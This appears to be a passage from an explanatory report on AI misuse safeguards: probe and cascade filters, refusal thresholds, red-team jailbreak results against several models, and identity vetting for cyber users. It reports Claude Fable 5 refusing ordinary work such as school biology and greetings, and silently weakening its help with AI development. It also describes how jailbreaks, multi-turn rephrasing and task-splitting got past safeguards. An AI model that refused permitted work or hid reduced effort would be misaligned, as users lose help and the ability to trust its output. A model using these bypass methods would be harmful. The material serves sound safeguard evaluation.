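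Averaging also causes problems when the text is very long. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested the probes by hiding harmful requests in prompts that consisted mostly of computer code, some close to a million tokens long. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of these attacks, because one harmful passage hardly changes the average of so many tokens. One design that kept only the highest individual scores caught every long attack but flagged 44 per cent of harmless long prompts.

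The researchers' chosen design averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless long prompts. It needed only short examples for training, and training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

The selected probe did worse on attacks that developed over several messages, missing 26 per cent of them, and it missed 42 per cent of attacks that another AI system had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the researchers instructed to act as a filter, missed 14 per cent of the first kind and 21 per cent of the second. However, having a full language model check every request could double the cost of the service. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has nevertheless put probes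 of this kind into the public versions of Gemini.

### A cheap check before a costly one

Developers can get much of the benefit of both methods with a cascade, which runs a check that uses little compute on every request and a more compute-intensive check only on requests that look suspicious. If the first check uses c units of compute per request, the second uses 1 unit, and the first sends a fraction f of requests to the second, the average compute per request is c + f.

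The first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built used a small language model for the cheap check. The model cost about a third as much as the expensive check and passed on about 10 per cent of the traffic, so the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small model accounted for more than three-quarters of that cost because it read all the traffic. They then replaced it with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run and passed on about 5.5 per cent of the traffic. The average cost fell about eightfold, to roughly 0.055 units, which agrees with the reduction they report.

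The lightweight check can flag many harmless requests, because a flagged request gets a closer look instead of a refusal. But a harmful request that it fails to flag never reaches the better filter. In their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the lightweight check's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. In the final version, the second stage combines the probe's score with the separate filter's, giving them weights of 55 and 45 per cent respectively.

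Google DeepMind's cascade applies two thresholds to a probe's score. It allows requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four generations of Anthropic's filters:

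| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attack attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100 | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.89 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.51 |

The newest system adds far less computing than the older pair. If the older pair added about as much to the computing needed to run a model as the 23.7 per cent that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest system adds less than 1 per cent. It also refused about a third fewer requests than the older design in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, 0.050 per cent against 0.073 per cent. They also set the new rate beside the earlier paper's 0.38 per cent, which makes the improvement look sevenfold. The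 last step improved protection but raised refusals slightly, from 0.036 to 0.050 per cent. Probes flagged harmless scientific questions more often than separate filters did, so scientists may notice refusals more than the average suggests.

### Where to set the threshold

A filter scores each request, and people decide how high the score must be before the system blocks it. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. No threshold separates the two perfectly, because some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones.

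When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. This weighting is reasonable because attacks are rare.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and blocks only 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones.

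| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Received | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Blocked | 99 | about 50,000 |
| Let through | 1 | about 9,950,000 |

The filter misses one harmful request and wrongly blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. It classifies at least 99 per cent of each kind correctly, but only about 1 in 500 of the requests it blocks is harmful. A company that closed accounts after one blocked request would mostly be punishing innocent people.

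Catching the last harmful request would hardly change this ratio. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05 per cent would help much more. The filter would then block about 5,000 harmless requests, but still only 1 blocked request in 50 would be harmful. The ratio also depends on who is using the service. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the original filter would block 9,900 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about 1 blocked request in 6 would be harmful.

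The same numbers make Google DeepMind's weighting look less careless. One percentage point on the false-positive rate is about 100,000 harmless requests blocked, while one point on the miss rate is a single harmful request let through. A developer that gives the false-positive rate ten times the weight of the miss rate is therefore treating one missed attack as equal to about 10,000 false positives.

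### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic chose a much stricter setting for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company also believed it could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin, and users experience it as the model declining reasonable requests.

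The margin makes errors less dangerous. If the filter slightly misjudges a request, or a minor jailbreak gets partly past it, what comes through is probably still harmless. Only a larger failure would let through the material that Anthropic most wants to block. The company made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch because it wanted to offer the model's other abilities without waiting for more precise filters. It later estimated that waiting would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

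Fable 5's filters cover three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers on a large scale to train its own. At launch, when a filter detected such a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the system told the user so. This fallback made false positives less harmful, because someone with a harmless question still got an answer from a capable model, while an attacker got no help from the stronger one. Businesses that build products on Fable 5 get a refusal unless they switch on the fallback, according to a page by IntuitionLabs on access to the model for biology.

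In its launch post, Anthropic says that the filters triggered on average in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.05 per cent of traffic that its weapons filter refused in earlier tests. The average also hides large differences between users, because Anthropic deliberately sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. A biologist might have seen fallbacks throughout the day, while a programmer might rarely have seen one.

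Users began complaining almost at once. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, told Fortune (2026) that the company had expected to block some harmless requests at first and was working on improvements. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, as saying that the system switched him to the weaker model on the first message of nearly every session. In one session, that message was "hello!". He said the switch happened without notice, contrary to what Anthropic had promised.

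*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an unnamed author, suggests that the blocking was uneven. The test put 120 multiple-choice exam questions on eight subjects to Fable 5, and the system blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered every question. Anthropic had meant to divert nearly all biology, but a filter that blocks more school biology than virology is poorly matched to the danger. The percentages are rough, because the test used only 15 questions per subject and ran on a single date.

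The filters also complicated independent testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused 9 per cent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. The model ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but significantly lower when testers counted refusals as failures.

Anthropic also limited how effectively Fable 5 would help with building advanced AI models, according to a passage from the model's safety documentation quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). As that title suggests, users could not tell when this happened. Users who know they have been blocked can rephrase the question or use another tool, but they may trust an answer that was weakened without their knowledge. Fortune reports that Anthropic retreated from the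 hidden limits after complaints.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in response to US export controls and brought it back in July with a stricter cybersecurity filter. The new filter blocked one reported way around the old one in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

For biology, by contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update reduced fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. Anthropic's staff rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the filter. People could then ask Fable 5 to explain laboratory results, symptoms or school biology with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology,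 toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. IntuitionLabs reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, kept this restriction.

The update probably combined two changes. Anthropic decided to allow more requests, which any developer can do by moving a threshold, and it says the filter also got better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. Only the second change reduces false positives without letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use content, but it doesn't say how much the filter misses. Without that figure, outsiders can measure how much more convenient the update is for users, but they can't measure how much it reduced safety, if at all.

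### When two layers are better than one

Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests would seem to miss only 1 per cent when used together. Out of 100 harmful requests, the first filter would miss 10 and the second would catch 9 of those, leaving one to get through.

This calculation assumes that the filters' errors are independent, meaning that a request which fools the first is no more likely than any other to fool the second. The general formula is:

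P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the two filters' errors are independent, the second misses 10 per cent of the requests that got past the first, so 1 per cent of all the requests get through both. But the 10 requests in 100 that got past the first filter may be the best disguised. If the second misses half of them, 5 per cent get through. If both filters miss exactly the same requests, 10 per cent get through, as with one filter.

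Filters trained on the same examples are likely to miss the same harmful content. If a constitution omits a dangerous category, every filter trained on that constitution may miss it.

Adding layers does increase protection. Sharma and colleagues measured this on a sample of attacks from the testing of their prototype. With refusal training alone, 14 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Adding a request filter reduced this to 2 per cent, and an answer filter then stopped three-quarters of the remaining attacks, leaving 0.5 per cent. Many of the attacks were weak because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. The filters also refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so the figures show what layering can do when a developer puts little weight on avoiding such refusals.

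Filters of different kinds seem to make more independent errors than filters of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters' scores on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests. A probe's scores agreed less closely with a language model's than two language models' scores agreed with each other, even though all three filters were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a language model stopped more attacks than combining two language models, and used less compute. The probe appears to use signals in the activations that a text-only filter does not.

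Two independent filters that each block 0.5 per cent of harmless requests will together block almost 1 per cent if either can block a request on its own. That is about 100,000 of the 10 million in the earlier illustration. A developer could instead block only the requests that both filters flag, which would make false positives much rarer. But a harmful request would then get through if either filter missed it. If each filter independently misses 10 per cent of harmful requests, 19 of every 100 would get through.

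## How long filters hold against people trying to bypass them

An attacker whose request is blocked can change it and try again for as long as the account stays open. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had bypassed the guardrails of every system it had tested. In 2026 it did the same to at least three newer ones. The effort this took varied enormously by company and subject.

### Hours of expert effort

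The institute's red team poses as attackers, often working with the company whose model it is testing. It looks for universal jailbreaks and counts an attack as successful only if it reliably extracts forbidden answers that are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without guardrails.

In the UK AI Security Institute's best-known tests, both on biological misuse, its experts took ten minutes to bypass one model's filters and more than seven hours to bypass those of a model released six months later. They used an already public attack on the first model but had to invent one for the second. That difference matters at least as much as the extra hours, because a novice could have copied the first attack from the internet but not the second. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop something similar.

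The institute tested whether more capable models are more robust, using data from a public competition that it ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many different models. It compared how often attacks succeeded against each model with that model's score on a hard science test. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in capability account for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. A more capable model can be harder to protect if it can interpret messages that its smaller filter cannot. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, attributes most of the improvement in robustness to companies' deliberate investment in filters and in training against attacks. He also warned in *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 conference talk, that time is a "pretty rough metric" for robustness.

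Companies have not put equal effort into protecting every subject. Davies said his team needed about five hours to break one model's protections against biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to break those for other harmful subjects. Some companies' models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The institute has also found that a model answered some requests in supposedly protected categories without any jailbreak. The seven-hour result therefore comes from one of the most heavily defended subjects. Biological weapons may also be easier to filter than most subjects, because they have few harmless uses and blocking them annoys few people.

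The institute's results from 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks. In April it took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks for AI agents. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version held. The institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer work by agents within days, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank that cites Anthropic's own documentation.

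The drop from seven hours in 2025 to six in 2026 does not show that guardrails became weaker. The 2025 test covered biology, while the 2026 test covered cybersecurity, which has far more legitimate uses. The attackers had also improved. In February 2026 the institute (UK AISI) announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies had said a few months earlier that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks.

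### The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model that preceded GPT-6 Astra, gives the most detailed account of such a test. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the system, and the institute attacked it again in the next round. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks carried out by agents, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them.

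Unlike an ordinary attacker, the institute could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the AI system that judged the requests, and it saw immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. An outsider sees only whether the model answered, so a criminal would probably need more time than "within hours" suggests. But the result shows how quickly experts can find a weakness when they have this information, and some of it might leak.

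OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak completed 10 per cent of them. OpenAI then added protections that reduced this to zero.

The zero applies only to that attack. OpenAI also worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks the institute had reported before launch, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

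The experiment also undermines the hope that a jailbroken model gives poor answers. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it. An attacker who got past the filters would have had almost the model's full ability.

### What FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak means

Tests by a few experts are hard to repeat on every model, and their results depend on the experts' skill and luck. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation that also tests unreleased models for developers, wanted to compare companies on equal terms. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models.

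The researchers gathered 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code collections and online forums. They adapted the ideas instead of copying published prompts word for word, because developers tend to block those prompts. The blocks combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer chose.

The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each field. Half asked for technical information with little legitimate use, and half openly stated a harmful aim. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers dropped weak attacks early. An attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers ran the attacks that passed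 both tests on all 72 requests in that field.

FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the full set of 72 requests (75 per cent) in at least one field. This threshold distinguishes reusable methods from attacks that succeed by luck.

Automated graders decided whether each answer gave real help. People checked a sample of 600 answers and found that the graders had wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones. The counts in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

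| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For the first two models, the cost is what the researchers spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. But an attacker needs only one, and variants of the same trick are not separate weaknesses, so Timm and colleagues also made a second estimate, which counts near-copies for less and assumes that the attacker abandons unpromising attacks early. Outside biology, the estimated cost is then between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. The second estimate does not change the order of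 the models.

Both estimates cover the price of queries for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out the work of building the tools, and of opening new accounts if the company closes the old ones. The dollar amounts are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The researchers checked whether the answers were relevant and specific enough to act on, but not whether they were accurate.

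Biology was again the best-protected field. Random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models, so the second estimate for biology is over $14,000 even for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten of the expert's attacks had worked in biology on the previous version of Grok, but none worked on Grok 4.5, which did no better than its predecessor in the other fields. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every field. The paper does not support this, because it counts an attack even if it works in only one field, and its random search found none that worked for biology.

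FAR.AI has turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably produces help with weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers say that other companies already defend against every class of attack in which they found a weakness. If they are right, a developer that fails cannot credibly claim that nobody knows how to solve the problem. The launch post calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", so passing does not show that a developer's safeguards are secure.

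### Why a score of zero proves little

GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero when FAR.AI tested it in the week after OpenAI published the institute's successes against the model. Claude Fable 5 also scored zero, as did the older GPT-5.5 in an earlier round, although the institute had broken both. The results are compatible because FAR.AI and the institute searched for bypasses in different ways.

FAR.AI wrote each attack in advance, including the second message that some attacks used. The researchers left out methods that learn from the target's responses, because repeating such a search across so many attacks and requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that these methods can work particularly well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The institute's experts could adapt their attacks, and when attacking GPT-5.6 Sol they also had inside information.

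A simple calculation shows how much a zero can establish even without adaptive attackers. If a fraction p of all the attacks in the pool worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If 3 in every 1,000 attacks in the pool work, the chance of seeing no successes in 1,000 attempts is about 5 per cent. A tester who sees none can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in every 1,000 work. But the pool contains more than 100 million attacks, so about 300,000 of them could still work. The result also provides no information about attacks outside the pool.

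The $14,000 figure comes from the same kind of calculation. It is a minimum for somebody who searches this pool at random, and a skilled attacker wouldn't search that way. On Grok 4.5, about 6 per cent of the attacks chosen at random were universal, compared with 77 per cent of those the expert red-teamer chose.

Even so, the same attacks that broke two models hundreds of times produced no reusable jailbreak on the other two. Someone who assembles attacks from public forums without understanding them well would probably fail against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but succeed against Grok 4.5.

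### Attacks that continue after a refusal

In May 2026 the technology company Cisco published a study of persistent attacks on AI models. It tested 15 closed models from five companies with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over several messages, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or adding context.

Most models were much easier to bypass over a multi-turn conversation than with a single prompt. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the longer attacks raised the success rate from a few per cent to nearly 25 per cent against GPT-5.4, and from about 18 to 73 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's Claude models refused single prompts best, but 11 to 16 per cent of the longer attacks on them succeeded. Grok 4.1 Fast did worst, at 88 per cent. Switching on its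 reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, roughly halved that rate, so a buyer cannot tell from the model's name alone which level of protection applies.

Amazon's three Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Single prompts got past Nova 2 Lite relatively often, but longer attacks succeeded about 8 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of any model. Ranking the models by their single-prompt results would therefore have put some of them in the wrong order for resistance to a persistent attacker.

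Cisco's ranking also measures something different from FAR.AI's. Cisco counts the share of all attacks that succeed, whereas FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks, attacks that each succeed on at least three-quarters of the requests in a field. If 100 attacks on one model each work on a quarter of the requests, the model's failure rate is 25 per cent, but it has no universal jailbreak. If 99 attacks on a second model never work and one works 90 per cent of the time, its failure rate is under 1 per cent, but anyone who finds the working attack can rely on it. The second model would therefore rank as safer than the first on Cisco's measure but less safe on FAR.AI's.

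The two studies also used different requests and tested different versions of the models. Cisco's single prompts succeeded most often at eliciting hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while FAR.AI tested only requests about weapons and cyberattacks, where companies have invested most in defence. Claude models nevertheless did well in both studies, and Grok and Gemini models did badly, so the broad pattern does not depend on one method. Finer comparisons are less reliable. A technical report from the research organisation GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, notes that there is not yet an agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare across models.

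Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, told Help Net Security that the guardrails companies add around a model reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. She raised the question, for buyers, of how well a model withstands an attacker who adapts. The institute's tests come closest to measuring this, but they rely on scarce experts and cover few models.

### Breakable and useless

A guardrail can still be useful even if experts can always break it, since few security measures are unbreakable. Testers rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools, and that delay is valuable because an alarm may bring the police before the burglar gets in.

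OpenAI similarly accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and tries to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Meanwhile, its systems look for accounts that show suspicious patterns, and it can restrict or close those accounts. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to require dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially.

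Needing many answers sharply lowers an attacker's chance of success only if a refusal forces them to start again. Suppose a project needs 20 answers and each attempt has a 25 per cent chance of success. The chance of getting all 20 without a refusal is less than one in a trillion. But an attacker who can retry each question needs only about 80 attempts on average, and that figure grows in proportion to the number of questions.

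The company has a better chance of stopping this attacker if it notices the roughly 60 failed attempts. If it closed an account after five blocked requests, the attacker would use up about a dozen accounts. Someone with a universal jailbreak that works 90 per cent of the time would need about 22 attempts, only two of which would fail, and might finish the project on the first account. Detecting failed attempts is much more useful against people who have no universal jailbreak.

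Searching for a bypass can also be conspicuous. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, after a model refused a request, the institute's team sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture. The institute had permission, but a criminal who did the same on a monitored service would risk losing the account, and perhaps being identified, long before the search succeeded. FAR.AI's prices omit this risk, so they probably understate the difficulty for someone who has to stay hidden.

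The strongest objection is that only one person has to find a jailbreak, because sharing it afterwards takes almost no effort. The security company ZeroFox reports in *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) that a user of a criminal forum claimed people sell jailbreak prompts cheaply on Telegram. ZeroFox does not establish that the prompts work, but such a market is plausible. If one existed for a well-defended model, the seven hours or $14,000 it took to find the attack would not deter buyers.

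However, a seller who advertises a jailbreak widely also alerts the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Filters therefore hold best when the developer repairs them faster than working attacks spread. Public jailbreaks are easy to get but should not last long on a model whose developer responds quickly. A secret one may last much longer, but each group that wants one must find it or know somebody who has.

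Effort and delay will not stop everyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models to get help with weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These groups are prepared to spend time on bypassing filters. It is reasonable to guess that the effort deters most would-be attackers, but the tests described here could not measure how many less committed people give up after a few refusals, because the testers were paid or otherwise determined to continue.

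Still, some specialists have become more hopeful. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has worked for a decade on how AI systems fail under attack. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* introduces him as someone who until recently doubted that developers could build effective defences against people trying to cause as much harm as possible. Davies is more cautious and thinks defenders facing dedicated adversaries are "a long way from cracking it".

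How useful a breakable guardrail is depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. For fraud or ordinary hacking, where the damage grows with the number of attempts, stopping nine attackers in ten would prevent much of it. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the one attacker who gets through matters more than the nine who are stopped, and is likely to be the most skilled and patient. A guardrail that experts can break in a few hours does not by itself give society the months it would need to prepare its own defences. It can provide those months only if few people are able to break it, they do not share their methods, and repairs keep blocking the methods they find.

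## Telling a harmful request from a legitimate one

An administrator and a criminal who want to test a server may type the same sentence, so no filter can tell them apart by the text alone. Developers therefore check who the user is and monitor what the account does over time.

### Four kinds of cyber request

In a post on the cybersecurity filters of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

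| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, stealing passwords | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
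| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, studying how a piece of malware works | Allow |

Some work in the prohibited category is legitimate. Defenders, for example, regularly practise evading antivirus software to learn whether their own would detect an attack. Anthropic still blocks such requests because helping with them would benefit attackers far more than defenders. It judges the activity as a whole, without trying to determine each user's intent.

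This approach fails for the high-risk category, where attackers and defenders both benefit a great deal. A penetration tester attacks a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester imitates a criminal by breaking in, gaining administrator rights and moving from one machine to the next. Anthropic says that context separates the two cases: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A user can answer both questions in the request, but anyone can claim to have permission.

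The boundary between the two dual-use categories is also hard to identify in a given request, and it moves as other models improve. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, since defenders need to repair them, but not flaws that only top experts could otherwise discover. A user who asks the model to check some code may not know which kind it contains, and the request filter cannot determine this either. A discovery that once gave attackers a large advantage can also later give them none. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it would have been dangerous then, but would add nothing today because scanners already detect it.

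Blocking most uncertain cases hurts the people who protect computers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The safety margin around Fable 5's filters makes this worse by also blocking some low-risk work.

### An attack in harmless pieces

An attacker can also split a project that any filter should block into tasks that most filters should allow. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group built software around Claude Code, the company's programming agent. This software split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether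 a password worked, and assigned them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate in isolation. The software tracked the whole attack and used the result of one job to choose the next.

The operators got past Claude's refusal training by claiming that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Many of Anthropic's customers could truthfully say the same. The group also mostly used standard, freely available testing tools instead of writing new malware, so a filter had fewer obvious signs of crime to detect.

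A stricter request filter could have blocked the network scans and password checks, but it would also have blocked the firms the operators were pretending to work for. To tell the two apart, Anthropic would have needed to check whether the operators really worked for those firms.

### Checking who the user is

Trusted access means giving vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which is for the public and has the full set of filters, and Claude Mythos 5, which has some of them lifted. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to the partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, and said it would expand access in consultation with the US government.

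Anthropic lifts only the filters relevant to a vetted user's field, which limits the damage if it trusts the wrong person. Security partners get a model without the cybersecurity filters. A planned programme for biologists would remove the filters on biology and chemistry but keep those on cybersecurity, so a vetted virologist would get no extra help with hacking.

OpenAI began a similar programme in February 2026 and has since divided it into tiers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company's approach in April as a shift away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who may use the most sensitive capabilities. According to a help page that OpenAI was using by the end of November, its programme, called Daybreak, then had two levels of approval:

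| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

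In September, OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber features from the first testers to users with Daybreak Blue. By late November, Blue users could use these features in GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval, and they couldn't use them at all in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

The lower tier makes little difference to the riskiest requests, even on older models. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports a test of such requests, including ways to bypass a login or gain extra rights on a computer. The standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent of them, the Daybreak Blue version about 2 per cent, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model, 57.3 per cent. Blue is mainly useful for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works.

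Applicants may have to tell OpenAI about their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. The company also verifies identities and requires extra account security and a legally binding agreement. These checks can confirm that a firm exists, that it does security work and that a real person has accepted responsibility for the account, but they can't predict what that person will do later. They also don't show whether a network's owner has agreed to a test, because permission comes from a separate contract for each job. OpenAI forbids unauthorised testing but leaves users responsible for complying. Even a user's nationality can be hard to confirm, and Anthropic could not do so in June 2026.

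Vetting by organisation excludes people who don't belong to one. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. An independent researcher who hunts for flaws, or a volunteer who maintains widely used software, may therefore be limited to a much more restricted model than a large company's security team uses for the same work. Approved firms may not pass their access on to customers, so a small business cannot get it by buying a product built on Daybreak. Anthropic at first selected its Glasswing partners even more narrowly.

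The developers also have a commercial interest in admitting people. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI's help page says that a contract or purchase cannot guarantee approval, but outsiders cannot easily check how strictly the company applies that rule.

A criminal can also steal access from someone who passed the checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker, probably linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who spent roughly three weeks using a victim's stolen API key, a secret code that lets software use a model on its owner's account. The attacker used the key to break into a French retail chain and attack other organisations. The case involved Anthropic's ordinary models, but a stolen key to a less restricted model would be worth more. OpenAI tries to prevent this by accepting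 requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses, and it leaves the reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them.

The same report shows why a good professional record is imperfect evidence. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If so, someone reviewing an application from this person could have found proof of useful security work.

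### Watching an account over time

Someone who reviews an account's history can add up weak evidence from many requests. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as honest users to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is still only about 1 in 50,000. If each further request of this kind counts as independent evidence, it doubles the odds again:

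odds after n requests = (1 / 99,999) × 2ⁿ

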